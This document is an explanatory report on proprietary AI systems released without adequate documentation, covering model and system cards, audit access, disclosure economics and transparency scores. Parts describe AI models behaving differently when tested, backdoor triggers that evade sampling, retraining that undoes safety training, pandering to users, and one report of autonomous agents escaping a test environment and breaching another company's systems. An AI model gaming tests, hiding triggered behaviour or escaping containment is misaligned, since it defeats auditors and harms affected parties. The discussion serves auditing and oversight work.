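# Proprietary AI systems released without documentation: consequences for safety, auditing and accountability

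## What documentation for an AI system contains and who relies on it

A proprietary AI system is one whose developer keeps the model private but sells access to it or lets others test it. Developers commonly publish documents covering such a system's intended uses, test results and known limits. A model card is the developer's published summary of this information. Some developers publish almost nothing, and a few withhold their names. An undocumented system is one offered for use without a model card, adequate technical documentation or a statement of its origin.

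Most people who need these documents did not build the system. They include deployers, who use someone else's model in a product or service, and auditors, who test a system or check the developer's claims from outside. They also include regulators, and the patients, pupils and job applicants whose cases the system helps to decide.

Even where documentation exists, it can fail to give these readers the information they need. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documents for five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, and reported that developers rarely update a model's documents when they make a major update to the model. They wrote that hospitals, schools and public agencies cannot see a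 model's risks, how its developer tested it or what changed between versions.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights of a proprietary model stay on the developer's servers or those of a partner cloud company. Customers use the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. An endpoint is an address on the API that is said to serve a particular model.

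A typical request begins when the customer's program sends text and the name of a model. The provider may add its own hidden instructions before the text, screen the request for forbidden content, and choose which of several models should handle it. The chosen model generates an answer, which the provider may also screen before returning it to the customer. One product name can cover several components. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, combined a faster model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that picked among them in real time, as The AI Research Center notes in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026).

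The customer sees an answer and a model name, but has to trust the provider about the weights, training data, hidden instructions, filters and routing. The customer also cannot see whether the name still refers to the same model as last month. Some names are meant to refer to different models over time. Google offers a "latest" name for its Gemini models and switches it to a new model at every release, with two weeks' notice by email. It advises most production software to use a "stable" name instead, and says that stable models "usually don't change". Several companies may also offer the same model under different rules. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's Claude models.

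### What each document records

Programmers need the API documentation first. It covers the available models and their versions, the limits on the size and number of requests, how long the provider keeps customers' prompts and answers, and how much notice customers get before a model changes or is retired. Requests to a retired model fail. Notice periods vary a lot. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. It told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30.

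Those promises cover only the withdrawal of models, not changes in how they behave. An API reference that OpenAI used in 2024 and 2025 classed changes in behaviour between dated snapshots of a model as backwards-compatible, meaning that they did not count as breaking anyone's software. A prompt that worked on the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o might work differently on the August one. A programmer who wants constant behaviour therefore has to specify a dated snapshot, if the provider offers one. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for dated snapshots of the fast version of GPT-5. The user did not mind the hidden instructions staying hidden, and wanted only a model "whose behavior won't change out from under published results". Providers eventually retire snapshots too, and Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models.

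Documents about how a model was made have a different history. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper gives dataset creators a list of questions about motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include who created the dataset and on whose behalf, whether the people in it knew and consented, and which tasks it should not be used for. When the team tested the questions with product groups at two large technology companies, the groups tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones if they were in a separate section, so the team distributed them among the other questions.

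Gebru and colleagues did not intend the datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains or as a way of tracking provenance, and they warned that filling one in could expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still includes the rule that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet.

The model card followed within months. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. The record starts with the person or organisation that developed the model, so that readers can infer conflicts of interest. It then gives the model's date and version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the conditions under which its performance might vary, the test data and metrics,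 the training data, the results for each group of people, ethical considerations and caveats.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" illustrates the use of a card with two examples. The first describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, which a buyer would want to know. The second compares two versions of a commercial classifier of toxic comments. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for the first would have misled anyone using the fifth. The "Training Data" entry in this example reads "Proprietary", followed by a rough description. Mitchell and colleagues accepted such secrecy. They did not want any company to have to reveal its training techniques, and they asked for basic facts where full details were impossible.

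OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released in March 2023, identifies the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and its training data as a mixture of public and licensed material. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. The company also said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing those two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

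OpenAI did document GPT-4 in part. The same publication contains exam results, a list of limitations and a long system card on risks such as disinformation and weaknesses in cybersecurity. OpenAI published a lot about how the model behaves but next to nothing about how it made the model. A footnote says that OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into the training data. OpenAI rightly left those results out, but because it had not released the dataset, readers could not search it for similar accidents.

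A system card is a longer release document that also covers safeguards, risk tests and the decision to deploy. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, defines a system card as describing an entire AI system, whereas a model card describes a single model. The form changed partly because model cards had become too limited. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the model card predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. By 2026 system cards had become one of the main ways leading developers publicly explain a release, in the judgement of Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026), and some run to hundreds of pages.

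Companies still use the term "system card" loosely. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes a whole product, including its router, while Anthropic uses the term for documents on a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the company's reasons for releasing it. A deployer therefore has to check what a given card covers. A company that adds web browsing to a model has built a system with new risks, even if the model's card remains accurate.

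Provenance covers who made a model, which earlier model and data it was made from, and who operates it. No standard document records all of this, so readers have to assemble it from the first line of the model card, the first questions of the datasheet and whatever the API provider adds. The omission used to matter little, because a developer's name was normally on the product. It matters more with an anonymous model, which is offered to the public by a maker that withholds its name. Platforms call this a "stealth model", and Ox Alpha is an example. Schemes for grading documentation do not yet reflect this change. The scheme that Mamirov and colleagues devised gives one point out of a hundred for the developer's identity and one for the other models on which a model depends.

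The table pairs each document with a decision that is hard to make well without it.

| Document | Who relies on it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| API documentation | A programmer building on a hosted model | Which dated version to fix, and when to test its replacement |
| Model card | A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes | Whether the developer tested the model on similar work, or ruled that use out |
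| System card | A bank that wants an assistant to act on customers' accounts | Whether the developer tested the safeguards in the configuration on sale |
| Datasheet | A researcher comparing models on a public exam | Whether the exam was in the training data, so that the score means little |
| Statement of provenance | A public agency with confidential files | Whether it may send those files to this operator at all |

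### Secrecy and other kinds of opacity

In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why an outsider may fail to understand a machine-learning algorithm. A company or state may deliberately keep it secret. The outsider may lack the technical training to follow it. Or the algorithm itself may be hard to explain, because a large model does not combine its learned numbers in a way that matches human reasoning.

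Documentation is missing mainly because developers deliberately keep it secret, although Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *MetaGAI* that many of the small developers who post models on community sites lack the capacity to document them properly. A company with the means to train and sell a leading model can hardly use that excuse. But outsiders cannot distinguish a test that a company ran and kept private from one it never ran. As a low-effort remedy, the AI Research Center suggests that a developer with good reason to withhold information can still publish the category of that information, the reason for withholding it and the names of those who may see it.

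Plainly written documents help somewhat with readers' lack of expertise, though a card of several hundred pages may make that problem worse. They do not solve the difficulty of interpreting the model, because a model card contains measurements of behaviour. The card for the smile detector shows that the program errs more on older men, but does not explain how its internal calculations produce the error. The developers of a large language model often cannot explain its behaviour either, even with access to all the weights, so publishing everything they know would not settle why the model gave a particular answer. This is a weak argument for secrecy, however, because a developer who cannot explain an answer can still state who trained the model, on what data, and when it last changed.

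### Access, and what it is for

How much an outsider can find out without the developer's documents depends on their access to the system. With query-only access, which auditors usually call black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Any paying customer has this. Inside access means access to the weights, the training data or the developer's internal records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) divides inside access into two kinds. White-box access exposes the model's workings, so an auditor can mount stronger attacks on the model or retrain it to see what emerges. Outside-the-box access covers the code, data, documentation and internal test results, from which an auditor can learn where to look. By that definition, a developer that publishes a good system card gives everyone a small amount of inside access.

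*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes query access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it does not expose trade secrets and partly because an auditor can attribute the evidence to the system with certainty. But the paper acknowledges that queries cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not yield the evidence an injured person needs for a legal claim.

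That last limit concerns accountability, which people often confuse with transparency and auditability. A system is transparent to the extent that its developer publishes information about it. It is auditable to the extent that outsiders can check that information or test the system, and accountable to the extent that somebody has to answer for the harm it does and put it right. Suppose a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants and publishes a long, seemingly candid system card for it. Its terms of use forbid outside testing, and no contract or law obliges anyone to explain or correct a ranking. The tool is transparent, since a rejected applicant can read its error rates. But it is not auditable, because nobody outside the company can check those rates, and it is not accountable, because the applicant has nowhere to take a complaint.

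One reason to check documentation is that developers have a commercial stake in favourable results. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if evaluators report it selectively. Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced model cards, had already acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in, and they recommended that third parties audit the models as well.

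## What outside testing can establish in principle, and the case for and against secrecy

An auditor without documents or inside access can send a system thousands of requests and count the failures. Suppose n requests produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the auditor can treat 3/n as an upper bound with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits this rule to Hanley and recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication.

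Three thousand clean trials therefore cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day on a service that handles a million daily requests. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need three million clean trials. Proving that a system can fail is much easier, since one failure is enough.

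The bound also leaves out whatever the auditor knew beforehand. For that reason, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises the habit of relying on it. The paper also warns that different ways of expressing prior ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an auditor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely should expect about 333 failures per million requests, while one who began with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, should expect about 167. The paper advises using all the available information and says to "be candid" about it. For an AI system, much of that information, such as the previous version's failure rate, would be in the developer's documents, so the buyer of an undocumented system has to choose a prior more or less arbitrarily.

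### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/n bound holds only if the test inputs resemble real use, the model doesn't change, and it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

A deployer that already has customers can make its tests resemble real use by drawing inputs at random from its own traffic. A buyer who is still choosing a model has to guess what those inputs will be, and a model card that stated intended uses and test conditions would help. The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of 40 questions count as much closer to 40 trials than to 3,000. A clean result also means little if the questions were in the training data, which outsiders can rarely check without the developer's records. A low average failure rate is little protection against attackers, because they search for the inputs that make the model fail.

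Missing documentation most undermines the assumption that the model stays the same. Suppose a provider's router sends 1% of requests to a smaller fallback model. About 30 of the 3,000 trials will have reached that model, and 30 trials without a failure can only bound its failure rate at about 10%. If the provider later sends half its traffic to the fallback model during busy hours, the overall failure rate could approach 5%, fifty times the auditor's original bound. Without version records or a description of the router, the auditor has no reason to suspect a change. Statistical tests can detect some substitutions from the answers alone, but only if the auditor knows to run them repeatedly.

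Documentation is least useful for checking the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently without its developer's help. A model card cannot rule out either possibility, because it comes from the same developer. Auditors can make cheating harder by testing through ordinary customer accounts, but they need inside access to do much more.

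### The argument that queries are not enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argue that even honest and careful testing from outside falls short. Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. A system accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so query-only auditors choose inputs by rules of thumb and miss rare failures.
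2. Many of the best methods for finding failures require the model's internals.
3. Queries do not reveal which component produced an answer, or why.
4. The developer's code, data and internal results help auditors decide where to look and trace a fault to its cause.
5. Developers can give auditors this access without serious leaks.

The premise about untested inputs is sound for rare and deliberate failures but weak for common ones. Many audits are about averages, and a random sample is enough to estimate an average. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that access to internals added little when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, though it was decisive for detecting manipulated answers. Sampling is nearly useless against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If the trigger is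 a string of twelve random characters, testers will not find it with any realistic number of ordinary requests.

Access to a model's weights helps auditors find failures. They can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would shift the output, and use the results to search for inputs that make the model fail. Auditors who can only query the model have to estimate these effects from many queries. With the weights, auditors can also attack the model's internal representations directly, or retrain it on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability returns. Casper and colleagues cite several findings that a small amount of retraining can undo most of a language model's safety training.

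They concede, however, that attacks using only queries can be competitive on language models, because text consists of separate symbols and the method of small changes works less well on it than on images. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones, which any auditor with only query access can also do. A developer might add that customers will never have the weights, so an attack that needs them is irrelevant to customers' safety. That is true only if nobody steals the weights, the developer doesn't sell retraining as a service (OpenAI sold it for GPT-3.5), and no outsider finds a prompt that brings out the same ability as the attack.

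Cen and Alur have the best answer to the complaint that queries do not separate a system's components, which is that customers use the whole system and query results reflect how it behaves in practice. Querying also works on models of any design. It suits a deployer who wants to know how today's product behaves, but is less useful to anyone who wants to know what the model could do if its filters failed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a commercial model's safeguards can hide its true abilities, and that limits on the number of requests may leave auditors with too few results for statistical significance.

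Asking a language model why it gave an answer is unreliable, because models' explanations of their decisions often do not match their actual reasoning. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. Queries can only supply examples in which the model did or did not pander. If no classifier could work out from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to political views. However, a classifier may fail because it is too weak to find the information. The tools are still immature, and Goyal and colleagues found that lie detectors trained on one type of lie did much worse on others, even with full access to the model's internals.

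The premise about code, data and internal results bears most directly on documentation. A developer who says which groups of people supplied its training feedback gives auditors an idea of which biases to look for, and a list of internal tests saves them from repeating work. But the developer chooses what to hand over and can steer auditors away from weak spots. Auditors therefore need to query the system as much as they need the documents, so that they can check what the developer tells them. Google, by contrast, argued when lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, and gave input/output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

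To prevent leaks, Casper and colleagues propose borrowing practices from other industries. Auditors could run their methods through a special API that never releases the weights, or develop tests on a mock version of the model and submit them for the developer to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. But Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet designed an API that is both flexible and secure enough, and that some combinations of apparently harmless outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The claim that these measures can prevent leaks is therefore a reasonable forecast, but it has not been established.

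How far the conclusion follows depends on what an audit has to support. If the assumptions above hold, queries can support a claim such as "the error rate on these customers' requests is below 0.1%", but not "this model has no hidden dangerous abilities", which even inside access may not settle. Casper and colleagues call inside access necessary but not sufficient for rigour, and reasonably worry that weak audits create false trust. But if only audits with deep access counted, developers would in practice choose the auditors. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators embedded in the companies and many outsiders with less access and more independence.

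### What a buyer can infer from silence

Buyers who cannot test a system thoroughly might still learn something from its developer's decision to withhold documents. Economists have studied this kind of inference since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or used cars with hidden defects. Suppose a good model is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $70 to provide, while a bad one is worth $20 and costs almost nothing. If buyers cannot tell them apart and half the models on sale are bad, they will pay at most $60. Developers of good models then cannot cover their costs, so they leave the market. As they leave, the share of bad models rises and the price falls towards $20.

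In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of good and bad AI systems with 330 people. Over 30 rounds, participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews themselves or handed the decision to one of ten simulated systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label that made a third of the lemons look good. Without labels, people used the AI too little when lemons were scarce and too much when they were common. The imperfect label improved participants' choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

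The label was less useful when nine of the ten systems were lemons, because three lemons and only one good system then had a high score. Another group in that market could see which system was good, but still delegated only about 58% of their decisions. The experiment is artificial, and a real product that was wrong 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions would not stay on the market for long. But it suggests that a small, reliable disclosure can be useful to buyers even without full documentation.

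If disclosure helps good sellers, they should disclose voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that under certain conditions nearly all sellers will, through a process economists call unraveling. In a simple example, five developers have models of quality 1 to 5, and each can reveal its quality truthfully or stay silent. If all are silent, buyers assume the average, 3, so developers 4 and 5 disclose. The average of the silent ones is now 2, so developer 3 discloses too. That leaves an average of 1.5, and developer 2 follows. Only the worst developer has no reason to disclose, so buyers can correctly treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

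If it worked for AI, governments would hardly need to require documentation, and buyers could assume the worst of every undocumented system. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight conditions behind the result. The AI market strains all of them:

- *Quality has a single dimension.* A model can be excellent at programming and careless with private data. Its developer can publish the programming scores and leave out the rest.
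- *Sellers know their own quality.* Developers often do not know how a model will fail, and a duty to publish can even discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings.
- *Disclosure is free.* Tests and legal review cost money, and publication may reveal secrets. When disclosure has a cost, only sellers above some level of quality bother, so the silent group includes mediocre developers as well as bad ones.
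- *Sellers do not act strategically towards each other.* A few companies lead the AI market and watch one another closely. Two rivals may both stay silent because easy comparison would force them to compete harder on price.
- *Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality.* They may not pay for one that protects somebody else. An employer loses little when its ranking tool wrongly rejects a good applicant.
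- *Buyers all want the same thing.* A school may want a model that refuses many requests, and a security researcher one that refuses few. Publishing the refusal rate would put off one of them.
- *Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.* Many judge a model by its fluent answers, or by a famous name, and never ask about the missing card.
- *Buyers know the range of quality on the market.* They can hardly know how bad the worst system is if its developer has published nothing. Disclosure may also depress demand for a whole industry, which is why even the makers of less harmful cigarettes kept quiet about long-term risks.

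The condition about buyers' conclusions may be the most damaging, because unraveling can fail if that condition alone is not met. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 212 students play almost exactly the five-developer game above. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, at no cost and without being able to lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers when it was accurate. Senders revealed a 4 or 5 almost always, a 3 in 89% of cases, a 2 in 41%, and a 1 in 6%. The hidden numbers averaged 1.58, but receivers guessed 2.02 on average, so a sender with a 2 had little to gain by revealing it.

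Telling receivers the average of the revealed numbers made no difference, but telling them how often senders had revealed and hidden each number did, and more senders then chose to reveal. For AI, the equivalent would be a public record that linked developers' silence to their systems' later performance. Counting how much each company discloses leaves out how the systems performed.

A company may also stay silent without having anything to hide. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, cite evidence that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings do not display them, while those with slightly lower ratings do, to stand out from worse ones. A leading AI company may likewise feel that it has nothing to prove. *No news is good news* models companies at risk of being sued for hiding problems. If the market expects such a company to reveal bad news for fear of lawsuits, its silence suggests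 that there is none. This reasoning depends on having a company to sue, so it does not apply to an anonymous model, whose users may not know whom to hold responsible.

### Trade secrets and rivals

Training a leading model takes expensive experiments, and a developer who publishes its training methods cannot take them back. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows that even a warning with no technical detail can help a competitor. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted the people who had to fix the vulnerabilities, but it also told rivals that such a model existed.

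In Ding's mathematical model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. If it does, defenders reduce the danger. But a rival also raises its estimate of the laboratory's progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. The rival may then speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories lose more when this happens, so they stay silent more often.

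Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, that a rival speeds up only if it thinks a laboratory is at least 50% likely to be advanced, and that an advanced laboratory loses twice as much from pursuit as a less advanced one. If the benefit of warning equals the less advanced laboratory's loss, Ding's formulas give a 25% chance that a warning sets off pursuit. Doubling the benefit, perhaps with a subsidy, doubles the number of warnings but also raises that chance to 50%, so pursuit becomes four times as common overall. An observer who looked only at the warnings would miss this increase, because half of them would still come from advanced laboratories.

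This is the most careful argument for secrecy in the literature on AI disclosure, though it is theoretical, and Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed any rival's plans. It also supports silence less than it first appears to. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even after allowing for pursuit. A confidential reporting channel can sharply reduce the pursuit that follows each public warning. Bond and Zeng reach a compatible result by another route, finding that companies with diverse audiences disclose less when the rules require all disclosure to be public.

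The commercial objection is weaker still for most documentation. A hospital that wants to know whether a developer tested a model on patients' notes does not need the training recipe. Withholding documents also doesn't protect everything, because customers can extract information through their queries. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used an API to extract training data and to train cheaper imitations. Casper and colleagues remark that auditors are less likely to leak information than employees, whom AI companies regularly hire from one another.

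### Misuse and security

A detailed account of a model's safeguards can help people defeat them. According to Charnock and colleagues, a careless or malicious evaluator with deep access could learn the filters' weaknesses and how to get around them, or get help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that never refuses. Stolen weights would be worse, since nobody could recall them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the risk from such access as a serious problem even with a company's own auditors. Full access to the most sensitive material increases the company's exposure, but restricting it removes assurance about the model itself.

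These are good reasons to keep weights and unpatched vulnerabilities out of public documents, but not to withhold a model's version, intended uses or data-retention period, none of which would help an attacker much. The same paper on internal audit identifies material that poses little security risk but whose absence undermines an audit. Security is a reason to disclose the operator's identity, because customers need to know who receives their confidential files.

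For the remaining sensitive information, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes access in proportion to the risk, with different auditors examining different parts of a company's operations so that none of them sees everything. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Query access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability would call for access to some internal signals and substantial information, and a step-change in capabilities would call for full access to both.

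### Legal exposure

A developer who lists its training data may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted material is lawful, so even a company that believes it has done nothing wrong may withhold the list to avoid an expensive defence. If honest developers attract lawsuits that secretive ones avoid, disclosure also puts companies at a disadvantage for being honest.

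That last point is a strong argument against voluntary disclosure, but it would be much weaker if every competitor had to disclose. The other reasons for secrecy favor the developer over anyone who might have a valid claim against it. An author has no way to know that a company used their books without permission, which is partly why the company's legal risk is low. Confidential disclosure helps less here than elsewhere, because a court may order an auditor to produce its files. It could still let an auditor confirm narrower facts that a deployer needs, such as whether a public exam was in the training data.

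### Cost

Documentation and audits take staff time. For an audit, staff have to set up secure access, supervise the auditors and answer their questions, possibly just before a release. Economic theory partly supports complaints about this burden. Dranove and Jin report that when cost is the only reason for silence, compulsory disclosure leads to more disclosure than is good for society. Compulsory disclosure can also distort behaviour, as when hospitals avoid the sickest patients to improve their published scores.

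Cost is rarely the only reason a large AI company withholds documentation. The most basic facts cost almost nothing to publish, because the developer already knows its own name, the model's date and which earlier model it started from. The accuracy label in Erlei and colleagues' experiment suggests that a short document can provide much of the benefit of a long one. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards for audits, to reduce negotiation, and one staff member to coordinate each visit.

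### Judgement free of brand bias

Makers of anonymous models can argue that people who know an answer came from a famous company may rate it higher for that reason, or lower because they dislike the company. Hiding the name lets a newcomer compete on equal terms and gives an established developer more honest feedback. Scientists hide labels from their subjects for the same reason, and a comparison between two models is probably fairer when neither is named.

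That argument justifies hiding the name from raters until they have submitted their ratings. In a drug trial, patients do not know whether they received the drug or a placebo, but the organisers do, and the patients agreed to take part after being told the risks. A platform could similarly verify the maker's identity, keep it on file for auditors, and tell users what will happen to their data and what the model is unsuitable for. The case for a blind comparison is also much weaker once people use the model for real work, because they are no longer there to rate it.

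### The terms of confidential disclosure

Confidential disclosure to auditors answers much of the case for secrecy, if the auditors can do their job. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Outside evaluators also often have little time before a release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

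The public sees only the verdict of a confidential audit, so it matters greatly who selects and pays the auditor. Dranove and Jin describe how this has gone wrong in other industries. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a motive to rate generously. Car emissions inspectors may pass failing cars because a reputation for leniency brings in business. More competition does not necessarily help, since sellers can shop around for the most lenient verdict. An AI developer who hires its own auditor, limits the questions and edits the report has similar opportunities to get a favorable verdict. Publishing the terms of the audit would at least help readers judge how far to trust it.

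### Seeing a system and controlling it

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt that transparency would be enough even if a developer overcame all these objections and published everything. They set out ten limits to transparency and criticise the tendency to equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

Both steps can fail with a language model. Even its developers often cannot explain its answers, and people who understand a fault may lack the power to fix it. A school might learn from a system card that its tutoring model marks down essays by pupils who are still learning English, but the school cannot retrain the model and may have signed a three-year contract. *Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that holding an algorithm's makers to account requires a critical audience. If no one at the school has the time or training to read the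 card, publishing it does not help the pupils.

None of this favours secrecy, because a school that knows about the fault can at least have teachers mark those essays. To get the model itself corrected, the school would need a contract term, or a regulator or court willing to act.

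## Counts of what AI companies disclose

The most detailed count of AI companies' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and several other universities have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which companies can build other products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

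The companies' scores fell into three clusters. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to other businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Most people who use AI therefore use products from companies that published less than half of the information the team looked for. An average weighted by number of users would probably be well below 40.

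Thirty-four of the indicators cover what went into building a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its size, test results, risks and updates. The remaining 36 cover what happens afterwards, from usage policies to the handling of security incidents.

### How a company earns a point

The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025, and seven agreed to report on their own practices: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Each picked a flagship model in consultation with the team and had four to six weeks to answer. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

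For six important companies that sent no report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team itself searched websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent built on Claude 4 also searched the same kinds of sources. For the average company, the agent missed information the team had found on eight indicators, but found more than the team had on 13. It also returned irrelevant passages, so the team checked everything by hand.

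If experts overlooked that much, some of the zeros for these six companies may reflect documents that nobody found. This is less likely for training data and computing power, where the agent added almost nothing to the human search. Most of what it added concerned policies and usage, and companies tend to scatter that information over many web pages.

Two team members then scored each company on each indicator separately. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion.

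In the 2023 and 2024 editions, a company earned the point for the capabilities indicator with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues came to think that descriptions as broad as "text generation" were useless. The 2025 version requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised the model for during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product. A company that only lists what its model happens to be good at does not earn the point. Seven of the 13 companies earned it.

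A hospital could learn from such a list whether the developer had trained the model to summarise long documents, but not how well the model does so. The scorers had no means of checking that the list was true, so they could judge only whether a statement was clear and complete. In the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, a scorer complained that DeepSeek did not distinguish the web pages it had collected itself from existing public datasets. DeepSeek had also written that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not intentionally added such material in the final phase of its initial training. The scorers would have needed the training data to verify that.

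A company can also earn points by explaining what it does not know. A developer that rents computers may not know how much energy its training used, and the scorers gave it the point if it admitted this and named the company that had the figure. They generally did the same when a contract forbade disclosure and the developer said so clearly. The rule is fair to developers, but it makes some high scores less informative than they look. The company Writer earned every point for usage data, yet no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM had said they do not have this information from their business customers.

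The companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. Without this stage the mean score would have been about 31. Disclosures made in reply to a scorer are legitimate, since the information is now public, but the final score partly measures how much time a company's staff spent on the index, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

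### The most opaque topics

The table gives the average percentage of available points that the 13 companies earned on selected topics, and the scores of five of the companies.

| Topic | Mean | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Usage data | 25% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing power | 26% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 11% |
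| Impact | 29% | 86% | 29% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
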